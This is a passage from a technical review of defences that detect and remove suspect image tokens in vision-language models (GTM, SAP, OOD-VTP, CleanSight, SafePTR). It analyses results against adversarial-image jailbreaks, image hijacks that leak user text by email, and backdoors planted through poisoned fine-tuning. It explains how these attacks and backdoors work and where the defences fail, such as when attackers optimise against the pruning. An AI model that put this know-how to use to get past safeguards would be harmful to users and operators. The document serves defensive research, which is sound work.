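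The ranking may still be useful. A token that moves h₁ strongly in many directions will score highly whichever direction the formula measures, and attacked tokens may well be like this. That would explain why the first-word score, which measures a different direction, did just as well when the attack changed the first word. If so, GTM works because a few tokens have an unusually large influence in many directions, and the theorem does little to justify the method.

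### A gradient measures a small change

GTM ranks tokens by the effect of a tiny change and then removes them completely. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the same mismatch in text models, where researchers use gradients to estimate what would happen if they replaced part of a network's internal activity. If M is the output number of interest, a is the current activity and δ is the change, then

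M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H now stands for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. A gradient supplies only the first term. When the change is small, the other terms hardly matter. Zeroing a token means δ = −e_j, the entire vector.

GTM's score also differs from the first term, which for zeroing is the gradient multiplied by the token's own vector. GTM uses only the length of the gradient. In the two-token example, multiplying by the vector gives 3.28 for the first token and 1.72 for the second. This ranks the first token higher, which matches the actual drop in the length of h₁ when each token is zeroed (2.99 against 1.56). The multiplication would add almost no computation. It gives the better ranking in this example but might not in a real model, and the published ablation doesn't include it.

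A gradient-based estimate can miss an important token. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes in language models. In cancellation, a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, so their gradients offset each other. In saturation, attention to one token is already so strong that a small change in the token's raw attention score barely alters it. If a token has an attention weight of p, the weight changes at the rate p(1 − p) as the score changes. That rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Removing the token with the weight of 0.99 would change a great deal, yet the gradient through its attention score is about 25 times smaller. An attack that draws nearly all the model's attention to one token could therefore be harder to find by gradient.

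Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the altered component. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a quick local correction doesn't work. They also built a correction that reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter model when it split the change into five steps. But a one-step correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, the five-step version repeats that work at every step, and a defender would need to do all of it for each token. They worked with text models and replaced activity from one input with activity from another, so the size of the error for zeroed image tokens is still unknown. For now, the argument for GTM depends on how many attacks it stops.

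### Results against attackers who don't know about the defence

The most varied test uses VMA, the attack that Wang and colleagues introduced. It optimises an image for one particular prompt until the model writes a chosen text. Zhang and colleagues gave it five goals: making the model write an arbitrary sentence (manipulation), disclose personal information (privacy breach), produce gibberish when asked about an artwork (watermarking), perform a different task from the one requested (hijacking) or refuse a legitimate question (denial of service). A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. These are the average success rates over the five goals:

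| Model | No defence | ECSO | DiffPure | GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.54% | 68.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Phi-3-Vision-4B | 99.09% | 76.36% | 0.00% | 1.64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.64% | 56.73% | 0.00% | 1.27% |

GTM performs nearly as well as DiffPure without a second model. Hijacking attacks succeeded most often despite GTM, in 6.36% of attempts on Phi-3-Vision and 3.64% on LLaVA-1.5. The percentages are consistent with 110 attempts per goal, so even a goal with no successful attacks could have a true success rate of 2% or 3%.

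Wang and colleagues proposed their method as a watermark for artists, who could add an invisible perturbation to their pictures to stop models from processing them. GTM removes that protection as readily as it stops an attack. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the undefended model responded to a protected painting with a garbled string, while the defended model praised its brushwork.

A second set of images came from ImgHijack, the method Bailey, Ong and colleagues developed in *Image Hijacks* (2023). They imagined an AI assistant that reads web pages and can send email. One image makes the assistant print a fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website. Another makes it copy the user's private text into a command that emails the text to the attacker.

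Without a defence, the fixed-sentence attack succeeded every time at pixel budgets of 16, 32 and 64 steps and with no limit. GTM reduced its success rate to 2.73%, 0.91%, 5.45% and 0% respectively. Without GTM, the leak attack succeeded 67.27% of the time at a budget of 16 and every time at the higher ones, and GTM stopped it completely. GTM also stopped both attacks when the attacker could repaint only a fixed patch 80 or 100 pixels in size, but it was less reliable when the patch could move.

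ECSO let through about 35% of the fixed-sentence attacks in the whole-image tests, and 99% of the leaks at budgets of 32 and above, presumably because an email command doesn't look harmful.

An attack counted as successful in these tests only if the model produced the exact target text. Bailey and colleagues sensibly chose this rule because a web address with a wrong letter is no use to an attacker. But under this rule, a defence counts as fully successful if it garbles the attacker's sentence, even if the user still doesn't get an answer. GTM does better than that in the examples Zhang and colleagues print. When asked for three multiplication exercises, the attacked model advertised the malicious website without GTM and supplied the exercises with it.

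In the jailbreak tests, the attacker used a single perturbed image for many harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates at each pixel budget, and each defence's average time per answer and memory use. ASTRA steers the model's internal activity away from harmful replies, CIDER compares information from the image and the text, and Guard is a detector that runs the model more than once.

| Defence | 16 | 32 | 64 | No limit | Seconds per answer | GPU memory (GiB) |
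|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.18% | 82.73% | 68.18% | 97.27% | 3.28 | 15.66 |
| ASTRA | 13.64% | 15.45% | 31.81% | 20.00% | 5.48 | 16.62 |
| CIDER | 20.91% | 17.27% | 10.90% | 94.55% | 8.78 | 18.49 |
| ECSO | 6.36% | 9.09% | 10.00% | 13.63% | 8.87 | 15.66 |
| Guard | 0.91% | 1.82% | 0.91% | 0.91% | 25.35 | 15.67 |
| GTM | 0.00% | 0.91% | 0.00% | 0.91% | 3.50 | 16.96 |

GTM and Guard protect about equally well, never differing by more than one request out of 110, but their speeds differ greatly.

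In the undefended row, the measured rate fell from 82.73% at a budget of 32 to 68.18% at a budget of 64. Any image allowed at 32 is also allowed at 64, so the best attack at 64 can't be worse. The optimiser evidently didn't find the strongest available image, which makes the test of the defence slightly too easy. The 110 outcomes may also come from very few images, since one image serves many requests.

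Zhang and colleagues partly address this by testing two stronger optimisers, APGD and MI-FGSM. At a budget of 32, APGD succeeded 97% of the time and MI-FGSM 95% without a defence. GTM reduced these rates to 6% and 5%, and Guard reduced them to 6% and 7%. At a budget of 16, 1% of APGD attacks and 4% of MI-FGSM attacks succeeded against GTM. The protection still works against these stronger attacks, although the abstract's description of "near zero" is a little generous at the larger budget.

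GTM did very well even against attacks with no pixel limit. The theorem can't explain this result, because it assumes the embeddings change only slightly, and there is no reason to expect that from an unlimited attack.

The published tables don't compare GTM with zeroing a random 5% of the tokens, so it is impossible to tell how much the ranking contributes. Small disturbances can spoil an optimised image, as the three-pixel shifts tested by Chen and colleagues did, so some of GTM's success could come from zeroing any 5% of the tokens. The sliding-window test makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, but it zeroed only consecutive tokens, whereas GTM can remove tokens scattered across the picture.

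All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test newer ones such as Qwen3.5.

### Running cost

GTM added 0.22 seconds (about 7%) to the average answer time and 1.3 GiB (about 8%) to memory use. The extra time comes from the gradient calculation, which runs once before the model starts writing, so it makes up a smaller share of the total when the reply is longer. The delay would be barely noticeable in a long description, but more noticeable in a system that asks thousands of yes-or-no questions about images.

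GTM needs extra memory because computing gradients requires storing the intermediate results of the forward pass. These results grow with the number of tokens, so a model that splits a large image into several views and produces thousands of tokens would need more than the measured 1.3 GiB. GTM also requires access to the model's weights and internal states, so the company that runs a closed model could add it, but a customer who can only send images and receive text through an API could not.

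## Why attention scores give conflicting advice

Ranking image tokens by attention weight seems to take less computation than ranking them by gradient, because the model computes attention weights anyway. Engineers who prune tokens for speed often use these weights to choose which tokens to keep, whereas a defence would use them to choose which to drop. In 2026, one group found that keeping the most-attended tokens made jailbreaks easier, while another found that it made the model refuse more jailbreak attempts.

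### Two ways to score a token by attention

Attention within the vision encoder shows which patches the encoder draws on when it summarises the image. An attention layer runs several sets of weights in parallel, called heads, and Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, average over all H of them:

s_i^img = (1/H) Σ_h A^h_{cls,i}

Here A^h_{cls,i} is the attention weight from the encoder's summary token to patch i in head h. For encoders without a summary token, the score is the total attention that patch i receives from the image's patches.

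Attention from text to image tokens comes from the language model instead. If T is the set of text tokens in the input, then

s_i^text = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_{t∈T} A^h_{t,i}

The encoder score doesn't depend on the user's question, so it can be low for the part of the image that the question is about. In an example from Kang and colleagues, an image-based pruning method kept the prominent features of a photographed calculator but discarded the brand name, which the user had asked about.

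A high encoder score doesn't always mark an object, either. *HiRED* (Arif, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a picture of a bird, the summary token attended to the bird in the encoder's first layers but to both the bird and the background in the last ones. The encoder's later layers store information about the whole image in a few background patches.

The text score does depend on the question, but its quality varies with the layer. Kang and colleagues divided images into eight regions, hid each region in turn and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Text-to-image attention was a poor guide to which regions mattered in early layers, but a much better one in the middle layers. When they pruned 80% of the tokens under a fixed computing budget, choosing them halfway through the language model preserved 92.8% of its original performance, compared with 84.9% when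 they chose a quarter of the way through.

### Pruning for speed makes jailbreaks easier

Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested six speed-oriented methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each removed the 75% of image tokens it ranked lowest. The team averaged the attack success rate over three collections of jailbreaks: MM-SafetyBench; FigStep, which puts harmful instructions into the image as writing; and JailBreakV, which combines images with jailbreak techniques developed for text.

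| Pruning method | Ranks tokens by | Jailbreak success | Score on ordinary tasks | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.0% | 64.5 | 3.39 |
| Random | chance | 52.7% | 63.0 | 3.20 |
| TRIM | text and image | 62.3% | 63.8 | 2.31 |
| FitPrune | text and image | 63.1% | 64.3 | 2.21 |
| SparseVLM | text and image | 62.7% | 61.8 | 2.64 |
| HiPrune | image only | 59.8% | 63.3 | 2.79 |
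| PruMerge | image only | 61.9% | 61.1 | 2.51 |
| FasterVLM | image only | 63.2% | 64.3 | 2.74 |

All six methods raised the jailbreak success rate, by between 6 and 9 percentage points. Random pruning removed just as many tokens but left the rate roughly unchanged, so the harm comes from which tokens the methods remove. On MM-SafetyBench alone, random pruning made little difference until it removed more than about 70% of the tokens, after which jailbreaks succeeded less often.

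The problem extends beyond harmful writing and pictures. In the random-noise tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, models became more vulnerable as they kept fewer tokens.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini, two models that compress the image into a few learned tokens. Jailbreaks succeeded only 46.8% of the time on LLaVA-MQT and 32.0% on LLaVA-Mini. However, these models have to be trained to work this way, so the training may account for some of the difference.

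### Harmful tokens in a smaller crowd

The team's explanation is that background tokens dilute the harmful ones. Softmax, the last step in computing attention weights, makes the weights add up to 1, so removing some tokens gives the others more. Let S be the sum of exp(q·k) over the harmful image tokens, where q is the vector of the token doing the attending and k the vector of the token it attends to. Let N be the same sum over the harmless image tokens. The harmful share of attention to the image is then

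ρ = S / (S + N)

Suppose S = 2 and N = 8, so ρ = 0.2. A pruning method that discards mostly background might cut N to 2 and leave S unchanged, which raises ρ to 0.5. Random pruning that keeps a quarter of the tokens would on average cut S to 0.5 and N to 2, leaving ρ at 0.2.

The same formula can justify removing highly attended tokens. If a defender removed tokens that accounted for three quarters of S and left the background intact, ρ would fall to 0.5/8.5, or about 0.06. Whether the formula supports pruning high-scoring or low-scoring tokens therefore depends on where the harmful content is.

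It also leaves out the text tokens. Wang, Lyu and colleagues argue that including them wouldn't change the core conclusion, but it could greatly change the size of the effect. In the high-resolution model LLaVA-Next-7B, Arif and colleagues found that image tokens made up 80 to 90% of the input but received much less attention than the rest. If the text adds 90 to the denominator, cutting N from 8 to 2 raises the harmful tokens' share of all attention from 2% to only 2.1%. Harmful content would still make up more of what the model takes from the image, but it would receive only a small share of the model's total attention.

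The entropy column in the table measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the remaining image tokens. It is H = −Σ α_i log α_i, where the attention weights α_i add up to 1, and a lower value means more concentrated attention. All six speed-oriented methods lowered it. Among the six, though, lower entropy is only weakly associated with a higher jailbreak rate. FasterVLM had the highest jailbreak rate but the second-highest entropy.

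In a more informative test, the team pruned with TRIM and varied how concentrated the attention was. They divided the image tokens' raw attention scores by a number τ before the softmax, which flattens the weights when τ is above 1. As they lowered τ from 1.9 to 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and jailbreak success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%. This supports the explanation, but flattening the attention may also have made the model worse at using the image. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, ranged from 60% to 69%, and ordinary TRIM, with τ at 1.0, scored 69%.

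In another test the team reports, removing the background raised jailbreak success on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 65.9%. But its results match TRIM's to two decimal places on both MM-SafetyBench and ScienceQA, so both sets may come from the same run. If they do, this test adds no separate evidence.

### Safety-Aware Pruning

Wang, Lyu and colleagues designed Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP) to undo this damage while keeping the gain in speed. It works on top of an existing pruning method, in three steps:

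1. **Find the suspects.** SAP multiplies the average attention that each remaining image token receives from the text by 1 − cos(v_i, v_safe). Here v_i is the token's vector and v_safe is a vector obtained by giving the model an instruction such as "Please answer this question safely and accurately". The ten tokens with the highest products become suspects. SafePTR, by contrast, uses only the distance from a safety instruction.
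2. **Restore some background.** SAP picks discarded tokens at random and swaps them for the lowest-ranked tokens that the pruning method kept. It replaces 10% of the kept tokens, or about 14 of the 144 left in LLaVA-1.5.
3. **Move the attention.** In every layer and head, SAP cuts the attention to each suspect by 60% and divides the amount it took away equally among the restored tokens.

If the ten suspect tokens received a total of 0.30 of the attention, their share would drop to 0.12. The other 0.18 would go to the 14 restored tokens, about 0.013 each.

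The team added SAP to every method in the table except SparseVLM and random pruning. Average jailbreak success fell to between 44.8% and 50.2%, lower than for the unpruned model. Average scores on ordinary tasks changed by between −2.1% and +1.6%. Adding SAP to TRIM raised the processing time from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds, still well below the unpruned model's 94.3.

The "up to 62%" reduction claimed in the abstract comes from a version of the defense that also weakens suspicious text tokens. That version cut FasterVLM's jailbreak rate on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, whereas weakening image tokens alone cut it to 54.6%. The paper reports no ordinary-task scores for the text version, so its effect on legitimate users is unknown.

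Although SAP restores background tokens, most of its safety benefit comes from suppressing influential ones. With TRIM, restoring background tokens alone lowered jailbreak success on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.9% to 63.9%. Moving attention away from influential tokens without restoring any lowered it to 53.6%, and doing both lowered it to 52.8%. Restoration mainly protected ordinary performance, raising the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, from 63.2 to 67.3.

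Weakening too many tokens can hurt the model's general performance. Doubling the number of suspect tokens from 10 to 20 lowered the MMBench score from 67.3 to 60.3, while jailbreak success fell by 4.4 points on FigStep and by only 0.6 on MM-SafetyBench. The second ten tokens evidently included many that the model needed to answer ordinary questions.

### Removing the least-attended tokens can also help

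Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) view pruning much more favourably in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. Their method, OOD-VTP, removes the image tokens that the text attends to least. They reason that these tokens fit poorly with the language model's representation of text and so disrupt its safety training. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the data a model learned from.

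At a chosen layer, the method gives image token j the distance

D(v_j) = min_{t∈T′} (−A_{t,j})

where T′ is the last half of the text tokens and A_{t,j} is the attention from text token t to image token j, averaged over heads. The minus sign means that a token has a small distance if even one of those text tokens attends to it strongly. OOD-VTP deletes the tokens with the largest distances, usually 50% or 75% of the total. It therefore keeps high scorers, just as many speed-oriented methods do.

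The team measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused harmful requests, so higher figures are better. FastV is designed for speed and usually ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from the text in an early layer of the language model.

| Benchmark | No pruning | FastV | OOD-VTP | Layer chosen for OOD-VTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 19.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 13 |
| HADES | 8.5% | 29.8% | 30.0% | 2 |
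| MM-SafetyBench | 33.7% | 38.2% | 39.5% | 11 |
| Average | 20.4% | 22.7% | 33.7% | |

OOD-VTP raised the average by 13 points, but its advantage over FastV comes almost entirely from SafeBench. On another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it raised the refusal rate from 15.5% to 24.4%. Average pooling, which merges tokens without ranking them, reached 21.3%.

To find the best layer, Gu and colleagues set aside 30% of each benchmark and tried all 28 layers of the language model, removing 25%, 50% or 75% of the tokens. They then tested the best combination on the other 70%. An operator doesn't know which benchmark an incoming image resembles, so the results for a single fixed layer are more relevant to real use. At layer 14, the refusal rate was 30.5% on SafeBench, nearly as good as before, and 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench, only two points above the rate without pruning. The team gives no layer-14 result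 for HADES, where the useful layers in the search ranged from 1 to 12.

Removing the most-attended tokens instead made refusals drop sharply, and random removal gave results in between. Taken at face value, this is evidence against a defence that drops tokens with high attention scores.

OOD-VTP had little effect on general performance but made the model worse at reading text in images. On MME, which covers 14 perception and reasoning tasks, the score went from 2,295 to 2,302. On OCRBench, which tests reading with 1,000 questions, it fell from 861 to 753 when the method removed 75% of the tokens. Removing only 25% left the OCRBench score at 855 and still raised refusals on SafeBench from 19.0% to 25.5%, so it may be the better compromise for a system that handles documents.

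AdaShield, a simpler defence that adds a protective prompt, did much better on SafeBench, raising refusals to 72.0%. Adding OOD-VTP raised them to 93.8%. AdaShield lowered the MME score to 2,242, and the combination lowered it to 2,200.

### OOD-VTP against altered pixels

The main test against perturbation-based attacks provides little evidence of how well OOD-VTP works, because most of the attacks failed to transfer to the model being tested. Gu and colleagues took images that another group had optimised against Qwen2-VL and tested them on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, which refused between 90% and 93% of the requests with no defence. OOD-VTP raised the refusal rate to between 97% and 99%.

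In a more useful test, the attacker had the weights of Qwen2.5-VL and optimised each image to make the reply begin "Sure, here is". Against the undefended model, 58% to 66% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the pixel budget. OOD-VTP reduced this to 4% to 14% when the attacker didn't account for the pruning, and to 12% to 32% when the attacker optimised the image with the pruning in place.

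Removing the least-attended tokens also spoils many pixel attacks, which makes it harder to know why GTM works. GTM removes a few tokens with large gradients, while OOD-VTP removes many tokens with little attention, yet both stop most attacks that weren't designed to evade them. This makes it more likely that some of GTM's success comes from the fragility of optimised images rather than from how it ranks tokens.

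Stopping a jailbreak is also easier than recovering a correct answer. CAGE, the attack on compressed models, cut accuracy on the question-answering benchmark GQA from 60.3% to 39.2% without pruning and from 60.5% to 39.7% with OOD-VTP.

### Removing the most-attended tokens stops backdoors

Attention has been a more reliable guide to backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's fine-tuning examples so that it behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small square, appears in the image, and then gives a reply the attacker chose. Unlike the other attacks, this requires access to the training process.

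In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples contained a trigger, and in most of the attacks the model learned to answer images containing the trigger with "You have been hacked lol." The triggers included a 30-pixel patch, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the photograph and an almost invisible warping of the whole image.

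Triggered images drew the model's attention away from the user's words. When the team forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger in the image was unchanged. This is good evidence that the shift in attention causes the behaviour rather than being a side effect.

Their defence, CleanSight, first decides whether an image is suspicious. In layers 10 to 12 of the language model, it calculates for each head

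(total attention to the image tokens) / (total attention to the prompt tokens)

and compares the results with those from 200 clean examples. If they are unusual enough, CleanSight masks every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of the attention from any head at layer 12. Later layers then ignore those tokens.

On VQA-v2, six types of backdoor worked 98.8% to 100% of the time without a defence. CleanSight stopped five of them completely and reduced the sixth's success rate to 3.1%. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than about three points for most of the attacks. CleanSight needs the detector to preserve this accuracy, which fell from 63–68% to 52–54% when the team masked tokens in every image. The defence also stopped every backdoor tested in Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

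Deleting 90% of the image tokens at random left the attack success rate at almost 100%, so the choice of tokens matters.

But CleanSight probably removes much more than the trigger. Even if the image received only 10% of a head's attention, spread evenly over 576 tokens, each token would get 0.00017, which is above the threshold. The random test also suggests that the trigger's influence extends beyond the tokens that cover it. A 30-pixel patch in the corner of a 336-pixel image covers about nine tokens, and random removal would delete all nine about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The patch attack still worked every time, so other image tokens must also have carried its effect.

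*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) obtained similar results by zeroing tokens that received abnormally high attention. On ScienceQA, it cut a backdoor's success rate in LLaVA from 99.6% to 0.8%, and the model answered 83.9% of the triggered questions correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell from 87.3% to 84.6%. With SparseVLM, which prunes tokens for speed, the attack still succeeded 96.8% of the time. PurMM was weaker on InternVL2.5-8B, where 8.5% to 31.5% of attacks still succeeded on three datasets. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) found that backdoors also redirect attention in the later layers of models that control robots.

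### What could explain the disagreement

*Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes token compression as creating both risks and opportunities for defence. SAP addresses the risks, while OOD-VTP is meant to use the opportunities. Neither group tested the other's method, so any explanation of their conflicting results is an inference.

The best-supported explanation is the layer at which pruning happens. Gu and colleagues moved FastV to layers 13 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL, and refusals on SafeBench rose from 0% to 29.5%. The model, the benchmark and the general type of score were the same, so the layer seems to matter more than OOD-VTP's particular distance formula. By the middle layers, the text tokens probably contain enough information from the image for the model to recognise a harmful request, so it can still refuse after losing many image tokens. PruMerge and similar methods discard tokens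 before they reach the language model, so the text tokens can't pick up that information first. The HADES results don't fit this explanation well, because the best layer there was the second and FastV did almost as well as OOD-VTP without being moved.

The two groups also counted different things. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted harmful replies, whereas Gu and colleagues counted refusals. If pruning makes the writing in an image unreadable, the model might describe a blank page, which is neither harmful nor a refusal. That reply would count as an improvement in the SAP study and a failure in the OOD-VTP study. Removing the most-attended tokens may therefore have reduced refusals without producing more harmful answers. Gu and colleagues had their language-model judge put such misunderstandings in a separate category, but their second measure, the "harmless output rate", still counts only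 refusals.

The choice of model probably matters as well. The SAP study used LLaVA-1.5, while the OOD-VTP study used the newer LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. Even between the newer models, the best layers for the jailbreak benchmarks differed, from 3 to 5 in LLaVA-OneVision to 2 to 13 in Qwen2.5-VL. Without a test of both methods on the same model, it is impossible to say how much of the conflict comes from the choice of model.

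The type of attack is unlikely to explain much of the conflict, because both groups used MM-SafetyBench, and SafeBench consists of images made with the FigStep method. It does help explain why removing highly attended tokens works so well against backdoors. A trigger usually has nothing to do with the user's question, so the model loses little when the trigger is removed, but it may need to read harmful writing in order to refuse. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples can also teach a model to attend strongly to a trigger, whereas an attacker who can change only the pixels has to work with the model's existing attention patterns. Unusually high attention is therefore a better sign of a backdoor than of an ordinary pixel attack.

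## Deleting, restoring or weakening tokens

Once a defence has identified suspect image tokens, it can overwrite, delete or weaken them. GTM overwrites them with zeros before the language model runs, and OOD-VTP deletes them at a middle layer. SafePTR deletes them in two fairly early layers and then tries to restore the lost information. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DTR, which keeps most of the tokens but reduces their influence.

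| Method | What takes the token's place | Where | Can the token come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTM | Zeros or an average vector | Before the language model | No |
| OOD-VTP | Nothing | A middle layer | No |
| SafePTR | Nothing, for two layers | Layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5 | Unclear, because the equation and the text disagree |
| DTR | The same token with less weight | The model's stored keys and values | Yes, unless DTR deletes it |

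### What happens inside a layer

Suppose a word in the question divides its attention among three image tokens, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the defender deletes the token with the weight of 0.5, softmax doubles the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they still sum to 1. This is harmless if both remaining tokens are clean, but if the attacker also tampered with one of them, the deletion makes that token more influential.

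Zeroing instead replaces a token's vector with zeros. In a language model without bias terms (constants added after each multiplication), such as the one in LLaVA-1.5, the token's key, query and value are then all zeros too. The token's attention weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), which equals exp(0) = 1 when the key is zero.

Exponentials of 5, 3 and 2 for the three tokens would give the weights above. Zeroing the first token would change its exponential to 1 and the weights to about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. The zeroed token still takes a sixth of the attention but contributes nothing, so the word receives less from the image than it would if the token were deleted.

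The zeroed token can even take more attention than the original. Exponentiated scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same starting weights, but zeroing the first token would raise its share from 0.50 to 0.67 and leave the others with 0.20 and 0.13. The attention weights alone are therefore not enough to predict how much attention zeroing a token will take from the rest of the image.

A token set to zero is filled in again by the first layer. Its query is all zeros, so its position attends equally to itself and every token before it, and receives an average of their values. From the next layer on, the position has ordinary keys and values again, built from context. The attacker's original vector is gone, but if earlier tokens also carry traces of the attack, some of those traces end up in this position.

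Qwen2-VL, on which Zhang and colleagues ran many of their GTM tests, is an exception. It adds learned biases to its keys and values, so a zeroed token still contributes a small fixed vector.

The effect of weakening a token depends on what the defender scales down. Halving its value halves its contribution without changing any attention weight in that layer. Halving its key halves its raw attention score, which lowers the token's attention if the score is positive but raises it if the score is negative. Halving the token's whole hidden state barely changes its keys and values in the next layer, because that layer begins by rescaling the vector to a standard size.

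### When removal comes too late

All these methods act after the vision encoder has mixed information between patches. If an attacker repaints a corner of the picture, deleting the tokens that cover it can therefore leave part of the effect in other tokens. The mixing is far from complete, since Neo and colleagues could usually make the model miss an object by replacing the tokens on and around it. However, an attacker can optimise the pixels to spread their effect across more tokens.

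Deleting an image token inside the language model doesn't remove the information that the question's tokens have already taken from it. This probably helps the middle-layer pruning of Gu and colleagues, because the question's tokens keep useful information from the image, but they can also keep an attacker's content.

How late a defense can act and still work probably depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues, who built SAP, tried shifting attention in only half of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers at a time. With the pruning method TRIM, 65.9% of MM-SafetyBench jailbreaks succeeded. Shifting attention in the first 16 layers lowered this to 60.7%, in the last 16 to 56.2%, and in all 32 to 52.8%. The late shift worked better than the early one, which suggests that the words had not absorbed everything harmful in the first half of the layers.

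A defender must also intervene before each layer adds up the tokens' contributions. The sum is a single vector, and the defender can no longer subtract one token's part from it. SAP therefore changes the attention weights before the sum.

### How SafePTR chooses layers and tokens

In SafePTR, Chen and colleagues first looked for the layers where jailbreaks take effect. They disabled whichever input carried the attack, the image or the text, for two or four consecutive layers at a time, and counted how many attacks still worked. Disabling it in the most sensitive layers cut the success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%. These were layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in MiniGPT-4-7B, another early open model, and layers 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2. Because the test disabled the whole image or the whole text, it shows which layers matter but not whether a few tokens are responsible.

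To find suspect tokens, the team compared each one with an instruction telling the model to answer safely and to reply "I am sorry" if the content is harmful. At layer l, the distance of token i is

S_i = 1 − cos(v_i, r)

where v_i is the token's hidden state and r the instruction's. The argument for this measure is that inputs that jailbroke the model tended to lie farther from the instruction than inputs it handled safely. For LLaVA-1.5, the centres of the two groups were 0.11 apart on MM-SafetyBench and 0.14 apart on FigStep. For MiniGPT-4 the gaps were 0.13 and only 0.02. SafePTR nevertheless stopped nearly all FigStep attacks on MiniGPT-4, so distance from the instruction can't be the whole reason it works.

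The team then called a token harmful if its distance exceeded a threshold. Harmful tokens made up 0.56% to 0.93% of the input in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and 1.25% to 1.66% in DeepSeek-VL2, so the abstract's "less than 1%" is correct for two of the three models. In one violent image, the flagged tokens covered armed figures and smoke, but also some inconspicuous background. Chen and colleagues suggest that some flagged tokens may be attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they depict.

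The defence prunes the 10% of image tokens farthest from the instruction, about 58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, and separately the farthest 10% of the user's text tokens. It does this to every input, harmful or not. It uses a fixed percentage instead of the threshold because no single threshold value suited every model and input.

### How many tokens SafePTR needs to prune

The team varied the share of image tokens pruned in LLaVA-1.5. The first two columns of results show attack success rates. MM-Vet is a test of 218 open-ended questions about images. The MME scores cover only its perception tasks.

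| Share pruned | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 | 1,504 |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 32.1 | 1,511 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 31.8 | 1,524 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 32.3 | 1,538 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.1 | 1,402 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.6 | 1,318 |

These results fit poorly with the claim that fewer than 1% of tokens cause the jailbreaks. On LLaVA-1.5, 2.5% of the image is about 14 tokens, roughly four times as many as the team counted as harmful. Since SafePTR ranks tokens by the same distance used for that count, pruning 14 should have removed all the harmful ones and stopped most of the attacks, but about four fifths of the attacks still worked. Either most of the tokens that cause the jailbreaks fall below the threshold for being counted as harmful, or something else changes between 2.5% and 5%.

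Text pruning is one possible explanation. If the software rounds down, a 30-token question loses no tokens at 2.5% and one at 5%. The tables don't separate image pruning from text pruning, but SAP became far more effective when Wang and colleagues extended it to text tokens, so text pruning could also account for a good part of SafePTR's success.

The safety instruction may also influence the results. In the published equations, it passes through the attention layers alongside the image and the question, so the model may be able to follow it as it would an ordinary protective prompt. This can't be the full explanation, because the instruction was presumably also present at 2.5%, where most attacks still succeeded.

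### What SafePTR puts back

Pruning alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 30.3 to 24.5 and its MME score from 1,504 to 1,428. SafePTR therefore runs the sensitive layers twice, once with the suspect tokens and once without them, and combines the results before the next layer.

The published rule for combining them is

h_i = v̂_i if i ∈ P, and h_i = v_i if i ∉ P

where P is the set of pruned positions, v̂_i is a state from the pass without the suspects, and v_i a state from the normal pass. Tokens outside P, the ones SafePTR kept, get their states from the normal pass. But for tokens in P the rule calls for states from the pass that deleted them, where they have no state.

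On the simplest reading of the equation, the suspect tokens stay removed and the other tokens recover the states they would have had without pruning. The text tokens follow the same rule, so running two layers without the suspect tokens would have no effect on anything the model uses afterward. SafePTR would then amount to deleting the suspect tokens just after layer 8, when the remaining tokens could already have absorbed content from them.

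In their prose, Chen and colleagues instead describe "restoring previously pruned tokens". On that reading, the pruned tokens return after layer 8 with their original states, while the other tokens keep the states they formed without them. The harmful content would be absent from the two sensitive layers but available to every later layer.

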